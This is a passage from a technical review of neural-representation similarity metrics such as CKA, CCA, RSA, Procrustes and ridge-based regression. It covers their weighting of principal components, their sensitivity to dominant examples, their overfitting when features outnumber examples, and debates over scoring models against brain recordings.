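which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, so that rescaling a representation leaves the score unchanged. At 0.8 of the median, two examples at the median distance have a similarity of 0.46. At 0.2 of the median, they have a similarity of about 0.000004, and only unusually close pairs contribute. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) puts it, a small bandwidth emphasises local, nonlinear structure.

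When the bandwidth is very large, by contrast, the kernel is almost exactly 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ². After centring, this is proportional to the inner product, so RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and nearly all later studies have used the linear kernel.

### One formula for the three metrics

The relation between CKA, CCA and regression becomes clear when we write each representation in terms of its principal components. Let uᵢ be the values of the i-th component of X across the n examples, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be its squared singular value, which is proportional to its variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. The overlap ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is the squared correlation between a component of X and a component of Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that all three scores are sums of these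 overlaps:

mean squared CCA correlation = ΣᵢΣⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p1,

R² for predicting X from Y = ΣᵢΣⱼ λᵢ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / Σᵢ λᵢ,

CKA = ΣᵢΣⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²).

CCA weights the overlaps between the two networks' principal components equally, regression weights each overlap by the variance of the component in the predicted network, and CKA weights it by the variances of both components. SVCCA and PWCCA also give less weight to small components, but CKA does so symmetrically and without a matrix decomposition.

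In the running example, the long direction of X coincides with the short direction of Y, so their overlap is 1. The short direction of X and the long direction of Y have an overlap of 1/9. Each overlap is multiplied by the squared singular values of its two directions, 18 × 2 = 36, so the CKA numerator is 36 × 1 + 36 × 1/9 = 40, as before. If the long directions had coincided, their overlap would have been multiplied by 18 × 18 = 324 instead of 36.

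The metrics differ more clearly in two further examples. In both, each network has two principal components, and each component overlaps either completely or not at all with a component of the other network.

(a) X and Y contain the same two directions, but their variances are 100 and 1 in X and 1 and 100 in Y.

(b) Both networks have variances of 100 and 1. Their high-variance directions coincide, but the low-variance direction in each network is unrelated to anything in the other.

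| Metric | (a) Same directions, variances swapped | (b) Only the large direction shared |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Regression R² | (100 + 1) / 101 = 1 | 100 / 101 = 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | (100 + 100) / 10,001 = 0.02 | 10,000 / 10,001 = 0.9999 |

In (a), a linear map can reproduce either network exactly from the other, and a next layer could compute the same outputs from both. CKA is nevertheless close to 0, because the direction with most of the variance in one network has very little in the other. Yamins and Nayebi prove more generally that an exact linear match between two networks does not guarantee a high linear CKA. They also describe a canonical form of CKA that first removes the arbitrary scaling and duplication of units, and show that it equals 1 when the match is exact. The score of 0.02 is therefore a mistake only if the variances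 are arbitrary rather than something the networks learned.

In (b), CKA is close to 1 although half of the directions have no counterpart. The weights are products of variances, so a shared direction with 100 times the variance of another counts 10,000 times as much. CKA would therefore fall only slightly if one representation lacked a property like the hard one in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. CCA would give 0.5 even if the unshared direction were faint noise.

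### Canonical ridge as a dial

One can move gradually between these weightings with canonical ridge, which adds a penalty on large weights to CCA. It maximises

(Xw)ᵀ(Yv) / (√(‖Xw‖² + κ_X‖w‖²) · √(‖Yv‖² + κ_Y‖v‖²)).

A low-variance direction needs large coefficients to produce an output of a given size, so the penalty affects it most. In the overlap formula, the penalty gives each component of X the weight λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ_X), and similarly for Y. With κ = 0, every weight is 1, as in CCA. When κ is much larger than every λ, the weights are nearly proportional to λ, as in CKA. A penalty on X alone weights the overlaps by only the variances of X, as in regression.

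The penalised scores shrink towards 0 as κ grows, so they need a divisor. Dividing by the root sum of squares of the weights on each side gives CKA in the limit of large κ and, when p1 = p2, mean squared CCA at κ = 0. Kornblith and colleagues use a different divisor to recover R² exactly. The scores below use the first divisor for the two examples, with the same κ on both sides, in the same units as the variances.

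| κ | Example (a) | Example (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.9996 |
| Infinite (CKA) | 0.02 | 0.9999 |

The two examples are equally similar at κ = 1, and their order reverses as κ crosses that value. A study that uses canonical ridge therefore has to justify its penalty. Kornblith and colleagues considered choosing κ by cross-validation but objected that this takes a lot of computation and that the result depends on the sample size. They wanted to measure similarity rather than map one network onto another, and they add that a penalty chosen to improve predictions makes it less clear what "similarity" means.

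### Representational similarity analysis

Before machine learning researchers adopted CKA, neuroscientists used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in 2008. For each of two systems, RSA records the dissimilarity of every pair of examples in a table, and it then correlates the two tables. Each pair appears twice in a table, so the correlation uses only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity metrics, describes RSA as a family of methods that differ in the function that fills each table and the function that compares the tables. Common dissimilarities are the Euclidean distance between two examples' activations and 1 minus their correlation. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes that the original proposal compared the tables by Spearman correlation, which uses only the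 rank order of the entries.

Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA and CKA are largely the same once RSA includes a centring step. The squared Euclidean distance between two examples is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ,

where K is the Gram matrix. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes both and leaves HDH = −2HKH. When we take the cosine between two such tables, the factors of −2 cancel and the result is exactly linear CKA.

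The same argument works for other kernels. With the RBF kernel, the corresponding distance is 2 − 2k, which grows quickly for nearby examples and levels off for distant ones.

Without the centring step, the two methods can give very different results. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gives an example with three stimuli in which CKA is 0 but the cosine between the uncentred distance tables is about 1/3, the lowest value that three points in a plane allow. One feature per network is enough to reproduce this. If one network responds to three examples with 1, −1 and 0, and the other with 1, 1 and −2, the two features are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Their cosine is 18/54, or 1/3, but their Pearson correlation, which subtracts only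 the overall mean of each table, is −1.

With thousands of examples, the differences are usually smaller. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) applied RSA and CKA to brain scans of people looking at scenes, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. CKA scores were relatively high in a region of the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and low in early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

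### Orthogonal Procrustes

Orthogonal Procrustes does fit a mapping, but only a rotation or reflection. It finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖Y − XQ‖², padding the smaller representation with columns of zeros if necessary. The misfit that remains is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖\*,

where ‖YᵀX‖\* is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX. The CKA numerator is the sum of their squares. In the running example the singular values are 6 and 2, so Procrustes uses 8 where CKA uses 40.

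Procrustes gives large components less of an advantage than CKA does because it does not square the singular values. Dividing ‖YᵀX‖\* by ‖X‖ ‖Y‖ gives a similarity between 0 and 1. It is 20/101, or 0.20, in example (a), where CKA gave 0.02, and 100/101, or 0.99, in example (b), where CKA gave 0.9999. Procrustes shares CKA's invariances but weights each overlap by something closer to a standard deviation than a variance.

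### Agreement between readouts

The result of Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, that CKA measures the average agreement between linear readouts, follows from the same Gram matrices. Let z be a target signal with one value per example. The readout Xw should align with z without using large weights, so we choose w to maximise

zᵀXw / n − b‖w‖² / 2,

where b sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is w = Xᵀz / (nb), and the readout Xw is therefore proportional to XXᵀz. The Gram matrix thus turns a target into the signal that the network can most easily supply for it. The second network supplies a signal proportional to YYᵀz.

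The agreement between the two signals is their inner product, zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz. If the values of z are uncorrelated across examples and have equal variance, the average agreement over many targets is tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), up to a constant. Dividing by each network's average agreement with itself gives CKA. Penalising the size of the readout's output instead gives mean squared CCA by the same steps, and mixing the two penalties gives the same interpolation as canonical ridge.

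In example (a), the choice of penalty changes how closely the signals from the two networks match. For a target that is an equal mixture of the two shared directions, a penalty on the weights makes X return the directions in the proportions 100 to 1 and Y return them in the proportions 1 to 100. The cosine between these signals is 200/10,001, or 0.02, which is the CKA score. With a penalty on the output, both networks return the equal mixture, so the cosine is 1.

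This interpretation assumes that the targets assign unrelated values to different examples, but in real tasks similar images usually have the same label. Harvey and colleagues note that one can relax this assumption, or replace the average with the best case, the worst case or a specific task. An investigator who knows which task matters can therefore measure agreement on that task directly.

They also prove that, for suitably normalised representations, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts. The reverse holds only when the difference between the two Gram matrices is concentrated in few dimensions. Procrustes is therefore the stricter measure. This formalises an earlier observation that, in practice, representations with a high Procrustes similarity also had a high CKA.

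Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, drop CKA's normalisation and study the distance between centred Gram matrices instead of the cosine. The distance keeps the readout interpretation, since its square equals the average squared difference between readouts. The squared distance also has an unbiased estimator, which CKA lacks. Unlike CKA, the distance satisfies the triangle inequality (if A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C), which matters when comparing many networks at once.

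### How a few examples can dominate CKA

Since CKA weights each overlap by two variances, anything that greatly increases the variance along one direction can control the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when someone copies a representation and moves some of its examples. Let ρ be the fraction of examples that stay in place, and shift all the others by a distance c in a single direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

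ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/s · √R,

where m is the mean of the examples that stay, s is the average squared length of the rows of X, and R is the participation ratio. The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², measures the effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if a single component holds all the variance and p if every component has an equal share.

The formula does not depend on the direction of the shift. Once c is large, almost all the variance in the copy is between the examples that moved and those that did not, so CKA measures only how prominent that split was in the original.

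The effect is most striking when a single example is moved far from all the others. If its original length was typical, CKA's limit is √R/(n − 1). With 10,000 examples and a participation ratio of 25, CKA would fall to 0.0005, even though 9,999 examples had not moved relative to one another. Regression from the copy back to the original is much less affected. It loses at most the variance along the direction of the shift, because weighted sums at right angles to the shift do not change. Davari and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the next layer of a network could be completely unaffected by the shift.

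Davari and colleagues tested the result on artificial and real representations. The artificial one had 20,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, half from one cube and half from a cube beside it. Moving the second cube away left the arrangement within each cube intact, but linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2 (the formula gives a limit of about 0.11). RBF CKA also fell, except when σ was 0.2 of the median distance, a setting they consider less informative because it captures only very local relationships.

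The real representation came from the last layer before the output of a convolutional network, given 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Moving a group of images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes reduced CKA to nearly 0. One linear classifier still labelled over 90 per cent of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving a single image had a similar effect but required a much greater distance.

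Davari and colleagues then trained a network to change its own CKA scores while keeping its original outputs. They could raise or lower the similarity between all its layers and still keep an accuracy of at least 85.4 per cent, compared with 85.9 per cent at the start. They also made the grid of layer-by-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree and a sword. In the network whose layers they had made more alike, training had pushed part of one class far away from the other images. This is the mechanism in the theorem, although they had not explicitly trained the network to use it.

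Another of their tests is less convincing. They report high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network, a network trained on random labels and an untrained network, and object that the filters in these layers look completely different. But different units can span the same space, so the appearance of individual filters is weak evidence against a metric designed to ignore rotations. They also tested the layers with linear classifiers and found that they were not equally useful, which is better evidence.

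In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), Soares, Gawade and colleagues repeated the outlier test, moving 2 per cent of the examples progressively further away. They used 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and a vision transformer's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In both cases, CKA fell to nearly 0, while SVCCA and PWCCA declined less.

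Their own metric counts how often the same one of two examples is closer to a third in both representations. Outliers cannot change the result for a triplet that contains none, so with 2 per cent outliers the score cannot fall below about 0.94, and the observed score stayed close to that bound. This robustness comes with a loss of information, since the metric records only the order of distances and not their size.

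Soares and colleagues also describe the opposite failure. If a representation consists of two clusters that are very far apart, shuffling the examples within a cluster leaves CKA close to 1. The gap between the clusters dominates both similarity tables, so the arrangement inside each cluster has little effect on the score. Davari and colleagues cite a similar finding for real networks, where deleting small principal components barely changed CKA.

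### The case for taking dominant examples seriously

The main reply to these criticisms is that dominant examples can be a real feature of a network. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that very wide or deep networks contain long runs of consecutive layers with almost identical CKA scores. The first principal component accounted for a large share of the variance in these layers, and removing it nearly eliminated the pattern.

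Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a small group of images with similar backgrounds. The backgrounds were blue in one network and white in another that differed only in its initialisation. Excluding the most dominant 10 per cent of images removed the pattern in all three networks they examined, and in one of them 1 per cent was enough. When they tested images of a single colour, plain blue ones strongly activated the first network but not the second, and plain white ones strongly activated the second but not the first. The networks therefore responded far more strongly to a background colour than to anything else, and CKA reflected this response rather than a measurement error.

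The same experiments also support the critics. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks without the dominant component and lost no accuracy on new images, so the property that controlled the CKA score was not necessary for the task. Every kernel they tried was sensitive to the dominant images, although the pattern was strongest with the linear kernel.

A second reply is that the artificial shifts and specially trained networks prove only that CKA can change without any change in function, not that it commonly does so in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues accept this. They called an earlier workshop version *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*, but in the full paper they write that they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA and that the problematic transformations may never arise in many applications. They urge particular caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown,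 and recommend using several metrics, including Procrustes.

Procrustes is only a partial safeguard against outliers. Suppose two representations of 10,000 examples are identical except that one example, of typical length in the first, lies very far from the rest in the second. The normalised Procrustes similarity falls to about 1/√n, or 0.01, which is higher than the CKA score but still makes the representations look almost unrelated. A more direct check is to plot the examples on the first principal component, remove any that lie far from the rest and compute CKA again. If the score changes substantially, the original score describes how the networks represent a few unusual examples, and the new one describes how they arrange the others.

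## Overfitting when features outnumber examples

A few extreme examples distort regression and CCA less than they distort CKA. However, regression and CCA both fit weights to the data, and with enough features they can fit anything, including noise.

### Why all full-rank representations get the same score

Let s be a metric that does not change when we multiply its first representation by an invertible matrix. Let X and Y be two representations of the same n examples, each with p features and rank n, meaning that no example's row is a weighted sum of the other rows. This requires p to be at least n. Kornblith and colleagues prove that s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any representation Z of the same examples.

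To prove this, it is enough to find an invertible matrix A for which XA = Y, because then s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

1. The rows of X are n independent vectors in a space of p dimensions. Choose p − n more independent vectors at right angles to all of them and stack these under X. The result, X′, is a square matrix with independent rows, so it is invertible.
2. Extend Y to an invertible matrix Y′ in the same way.
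3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This is invertible because both factors are. It satisfies X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of that equation are XA = Y.

For example, suppose X represents two examples as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and Y represents them as (5, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 1). We can extend X with (0, 0, 1) and Y with (0, 1, 0). X′ is then the identity matrix, so A is Y′. The two examples are at right angles in X and point in almost the same direction in Y, with a cosine of 0.98, yet s cannot distinguish the two representations.

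Centring makes the rows sum to zero, which reduces the maximum rank to n − 1. The same proof works on any n − 1 of the rows, so the problem begins at p = n − 1. When p ≥ n − 1, a full-rank predictor gives a regression R² of 1 for any target, and CCA gives correlations of 1 even if only one of the two representations has that many features.

Convolutional layers can easily have more features than there are examples. The first layers of the smallest network that Kornblith and colleagues trained have 16 channels at 32 by 32 positions, or 16,384 features when flattened. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, but it has 50,000 training images, which they used when comparing CCA with other metrics. They remark that it would be odd for a metric to need more examples than the network needed for training.

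The theorem does not apply to inflexible metrics, because a rotation can turn X into Y only if the inner products between examples match. CKA can therefore distinguish representations even when p exceeds n, although its scores also rise with p/n.

### Scores for unrelated representations

Flexible metrics become unreliable well before the number of features, p, reaches the number of examples, n. Suppose X and Y contain independent Gaussian noise. After centring, each column of X points in a random direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the columns of Y span p of those dimensions. On average, a random vector's squared length is divided equally among the n − 1 dimensions, so regressing X on Y gives an average R² of p/(n − 1). With 1,000 examples and 500 features, the regression therefore explains about half of the variance in X, even though X is unrelated to Y.

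This null baseline does not depend on the number of features in X, and the data need not be Gaussian. The average R² over all possible shuffles of the rows of X is exactly p/(n − 1) for any X and any Y of rank p. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses shuffling to estimate the baselines of many metrics.

The mean squared CCA correlation is a regression R² after whitening, so its baseline is also p/(n − 1), where p is the number of features in the wider representation and n is the number of examples. With about 1,000 examples, comparing a layer of 10 features with an unrelated layer of 500 still gives 0.5 on average. The mean unsquared correlation has a higher baseline, about 0.64 for two unrelated layers of 500 features, because squaring shrinks numbers between 0 and 1.

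The largest correlations are even more misleading. Two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 999-dimensional space must share at least one direction, so the first canonical correlation between the two layers of noise is exactly 1. With 600 features each, at least 201 of the 600 correlations are 1. Even with 100 features each, where the mean squared correlation is only 0.1, the largest correlation is about 0.6, according to random matrix theory. A few high canonical correlations are therefore weak evidence of shared structure unless examples greatly outnumber features.

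When two representations are genuinely related, overfitting adds to the real similarity. If a regression with unlimited data would explain a share r of the variance, the fit on n examples explains about

r + (1 − r) · p/(n − 1).

With r = 0.8, n = 1,000 and p = 500, this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9.

### What held-out scores correct

A held-out score removes this inflation but introduces an error in the other direction. The error on a new example has two parts. One is the part of the target that no weighted sum of the features can predict, with variance σ². The other arises because the weights have partly fitted the noise in the training examples. The least-squares weights for one target have error covariance σ²(YᵀY)⁻¹. For Gaussian features with covariance Σ, the average of (YᵀY)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), where n is the number of training examples. A new example also has covariance Σ, which cancels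 Σ⁻¹ and leaves one unit of error for each of the p features. The total error is then

σ² · (1 + p/(n − p − 1)).

With 1,000 training examples and 500 features, the multiplier on the unexplained share of variance is 1 + 500/499, or about 2. The unexplained share rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so a true R² of 0.8 appears as 0.6. With 900 features the multiplier is about 10, and the same true R² appears as −1.02.

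| Features (1,000 training examples) | True R² 0.8: in-sample | True R² 0.8: held-out | Unrelated: in-sample | Unrelated: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 250 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 800 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −4.02 |
| 900 | 0.98 | −1.02 | 0.90 | −9.09 |

Cross-validation slightly raises the held-out error because each fit uses only part of the data. Five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples trains on 800 at a time, so with 500 features the score would be 0.47 instead of 0.60.

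Many neuroscience studies report the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Overfitting affects this correlation less than R² because correlation ignores errors in the overall size of the predictions. In this example, the correlation would be 0.89 with unlimited data. It falls to 0.80 with 500 features and 0.49 with 900, where R² is already negative.

Held-out scores therefore rule out a high score from fitting noise alone, but they do not make networks of different widths directly comparable. Without a penalty, held-out scores are biased towards narrower networks, whereas in-sample scores are biased towards wider ones. For example, a network with 500 features and a true R² of 0.8 would have a held-out score of 0.60, below the 0.67 for a network with 100 features and a true R² of 0.7.

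The theorem also applies to any score that fits weights on some rows of the two matrices and tests them on others. If such a score is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation of the features, it must be the same for all representations of rank n. A held-out score can distinguish between networks in this range only if it depends on the scale of their features. In practice it does, because many different weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the usual ways of choosing among them favour small weights.

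### Remedies and their costs

Ridge regression, like canonical ridge, limits overfitting by mainly shrinking low-variance components, where a little noise can produce a large weight. It multiplies the least-squares prediction along each of the predictor's principal components by μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the component's squared singular value and λ is the penalty.

This also changes what the score measures. The table gives the R² for predicting one network from the other in the previous section's examples (a) and (b), where the variances were 100 and 1. There is no noise, and λ is in the same units as the variances.

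| Penalty λ | (a) Same directions, variances swapped | (b) Only the large direction shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

The penalty therefore brings regression closer to CKA. As with canonical ridge, a penalty chosen by cross-validation depends on the sample size as well as on the networks. Two pairs of networks may then get different penalties, and their scores would measure slightly different things. Even a fixed λ has less effect as examples are added, because the squared singular values grow. At λ = 100, regression keeps half of a variance-1 component's contribution to the prediction with 101 examples, and 99 per cent of it with 10,001.

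Another remedy is to keep only the largest k principal components of the predictor, so that k replaces p in the formulas above. The model then loses the part of the target that depends on the discarded components. In the example with 500 features and a true R² of 0.8, keeping 100 components reduces the noise multiplier from 2 to 1.11. This improves the held-out score only if those 100 components alone could explain more than 0.64 of the variance. If they could explain 0.75, the score would rise from 0.60 to 0.72. If they could explain only 0.5, it would fall to 0.44.

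*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that variance in brain responses to natural scenes follows a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that people share these dimensions. It concludes that methods limited to the most prominent dimensions miss most of the information about the stimulus.

With very few examples, however, researchers may have little choice but to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026), ridge regression could not adequately predict individual neurons because their responses were too noisy. The study therefore reduced the brain data to 3 components and the network to 20, fitted a ridge regression on 40 stimuli and tested it on 8. Without the ridge penalty, fitting 20 features to 40 examples would still roughly double the noise. Reducing the brain data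 also meant that the study tested whether the network predicts the three largest patterns of activity across neurons, rather than the neurons themselves.

Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark of how well networks predict brain recordings, uses partial least squares (PLS). This method selects the directions in the predictor that covary most with the target, instead of those with the most variance. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes the standard procedure, which keeps 25 such directions and uses ten-fold cross-validation. PLS is less likely to discard a small but relevant component than truncation by variance, but noise in the target can influence which directions it selects.

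Reducing the number of dimensions seems to remove most of the effect of layer width. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) reduced every layer to 1,000 principal components before scoring it. The original number of features then had no significant correlation with scores for IT cortex, but for V4 it had a correlation of 0.46 among layers with more than 1,000 features.

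Random projection replaces the features with a smaller number of random weighted sums. It is cheap and does not favour any particular direction, but it may not remove enough dimensions to prevent overfitting. A standard bound states that keeping all squared distances among n examples accurate to within a fraction ε takes

4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

dimensions. For 3,000 examples and an ε of 0.1, this gives the 6,862 dimensions that Han and colleagues used. Their projection saved memory and computation, but it left more than twice as many features as examples, so they still needed ridge regression. At this accuracy, the bound falls below n only when there are more than about 7,700 examples. Projecting onto fewer dimensions would reduce overfitting further but would distort the distances more.

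Using more examples is the only remedy that leaves the definition of similarity unchanged. About 11 examples per feature reduce the noise multiplier to 1.1 and the in-sample baseline to 0.09. A layer of 500 features would then need about 5,500 images, which is easy for two artificial networks but difficult for brain recordings. The flattened layer of 290,400 features in the networks of Li and colleagues would need about 3.2 million images, more than twice the size of the usual ImageNet training set. Treating each position in a convolutional layer as a separate example helps less than adding the same number of independent examples, because neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the image.

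### How variance and alignment determine the score

Since regression scores depend on scale when features outnumber examples, it helps to know exactly how. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, applied a formula from statistical physics to regressions that predict brain recordings from networks. It requires two quantities for each principal component i of the predictor. The first is its variance, τᵢ. The second is the alignment Wᵢ, the share of the target's variance that lies along that component. With n training examples and a ridge penalty λ, the held-out error as a share of the target's variance is

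Σᵢ Wᵢ · κ² / ((1 − γ)(nτᵢ + κ)²),

where κ is the solution of κ = λ + κ Σᵢ τᵢ/(nτᵢ + κ), and γ = Σᵢ nτᵢ²/(nτᵢ + κ)².

The number κ acts as an effective penalty. Regression learns the components for which nτᵢ is much larger than κ and largely misses those for which nτᵢ is much smaller. If λ is 0 and there are fewer features than examples, κ is also 0. The error then comes only from the part of the target outside the predictor's span, multiplied by 1/(1 − p/n). This factor is almost exactly the noise multiplier derived above. If features outnumber examples, κ is positive even when λ is 0, so the shortage of examples itself acts as a penalty.

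Suppose two networks have 2,000 features each, and each could reproduce the target perfectly given enough data. All components of the first network have the same variance, while the first 100 components of the second have 1,000 times the variance of the rest. With 1,000 training examples and no penalty, the formula gives these held-out R² values.

| Variance of the predictor's components | Target lies in the first 100 components | Target spread evenly over all 2,000 |
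|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First 100 have 1,000 times the variance | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Two networks whose features differ only by an invertible stretch would get the same score with unlimited data. With limited data, their scores can differ because they distribute variance differently, though neither distribution is better for every target. A network predicts well when its high-variance components are the ones that matter for the target.

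Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 vision networks. They used recordings from the early visual areas V1 and V2 in response to 135 textures, and from V4 and IT in response to 3,200 object images. They trained on 60 per cent of the images with a penalty of almost zero and kept all the features. The formula accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in actual errors between layers for V4 and IT, and 90 per cent for V1 and V2. The ranking of the networks was also very similar to the ranking under Brain-Score's PLS method, so the findings probably apply to that benchmark too.

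The formula separates variance from alignment, so Canatar and colleagues could combine the variances from one network with the alignments from another and calculate the resulting error. They did this for a trained and an untrained network of the same design. For IT, the trained network's alignments gave a low error with either set of variances, so training had improved predictions mainly by aligning the components with the brain's responses. For V1, early layers predicted better than late ones because of their variances, and swapping the alignments made little difference.

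They also describe how the error is distributed. Two networks can have the same total error of 0.4, and so the same score, even if one network's error lies along a single component and the other's is split equally among four. Canatar and colleagues found a milder version of this in networks trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered to cause mistakes. These networks predicted V2, V4 and IT about as well as ordinary networks, but their errors were concentrated in fewer components.

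The formula also implies that the ranking of networks can depend on the size of the training set. Low-variance components contribute almost nothing to the prediction when examples are few, so a network that holds useful information in them can overtake one that does not as examples are added. Published rankings therefore apply to a particular number of images. The theory assumes that brain responses contain no noise, and Canatar and colleagues did not test penalties chosen by cross-validation, which most encoding studies use.

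### The dispute over effective dimension

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) took a more sceptical view in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, arguing that regression scores mainly measure how many dimensions a network offers. Their argument drew on models of grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any point on a regular lattice of locations. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) had trained networks to track their position from their own movements. The networks accurately predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, so Nayebi's group concluded that they were excellent models of it. Schaeffer and Khona's group trained over 11,000 such networks. Most learned the task, but few developed anything like grid cells, and those that did had training targets designed to produce them.

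The group proposed that the networks predicted well because they supplied a rich set of signals for regression to combine. In support, they found that held-out correlations rose roughly in line with the logarithm of effective dimension, measured by the participation ratio. Two other laboratories found the same relationship for macaque IT cortex and for human auditory cortex. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* that researchers who select networks by these scores have mostly rediscovered general properties of linear regression.

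The laboratory that reported the IT result interprets it differently. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, compared 568 convolutional layers and found that those with a higher effective dimension predicted IT responses better, after controlling for depth and number of parameters. They rule out overfitting because they scored the layers on held-out images. They also found that higher-dimensional layers were better at learning new object categories, and argue that high dimension is a real advantage that these networks share with the brain.

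Held-out scoring rules out overfitting in the narrow sense, but it does not resolve the concern that Schaeffer's group raised. Elmoznino and Bonner's own simulations show that if networks differ greatly in effective dimension and all overlap somewhat with the brain, those with more dimensions are more likely to contain the dimensions an experiment happened to sample. They then predict brain responses to new images better without being better aligned with the brain in any specific way.

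Canatar and colleagues used the same IT recordings as Elmoznino and Bonner but found no strong correlation between effective dimension and error. Two differences in method may explain this. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each channel over image positions before measuring dimension, and found a weaker relationship when they did not, whereas Canatar and colleagues always used the full grids. Elmoznino and Bonner also studied mostly one family of architectures and warn against comparing effective dimension across architectures, while Canatar and colleagues included vision transformers and recurrent networks. According to the spectral theory, there should be no general relationship, because the error depends on alignment as well as variance.

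Evidence from hearing also suggests that dimension is not the whole explanation. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* compared networks of the same design trained on different tasks with the same sounds. Networks trained to recognise words or speakers generally best predicted the speech-selective part of auditory cortex responses, while those trained to label a wide range of sounds best predicted the pitch-selective part. A general increase in dimension would not explain why different tasks were best for different parts.

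More data does not reliably identify the right model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted linear transformations of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. It then generated artificial judgements from each fitted model, refitted all 20 models to those judgements and checked whether the model that had generated them predicted them best. That model came first less than 80 per cent of the time, even with millions of judgements. The errors were linked mainly to how much the linear transformation had changed a model's geometry, and also to effective dimension. Overfitting should be negligible with that much data, so much of the remaining error probably comes from the flexibility of the mapping. According to *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, similar concerns have led some researchers to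 propose stricter mappings than linear regression.

A network's score can also change while its function stays the same. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) adjusted the weights of the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard to raise or lower its score for IT while holding its function fixed. The score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719 on the images and recording sites used for the adjustment, but varied by 0.039 on other images and sites. More than half of the range was therefore specific to the original data. The benchmark score is cross-validated, but repeatedly optimising against a held-out score can still overfit it.

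*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that very different models often get similar alignment scores, and that different measures rank them inconsistently. One response is to score each dimension separately. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* does this for artificial networks. It uses cross-validated regression to predict each principal component of one network from several other networks, then takes the median accuracy. A low-variance component that other networks share can then score as highly as a dominant one, even though it would barely affect pooled R².

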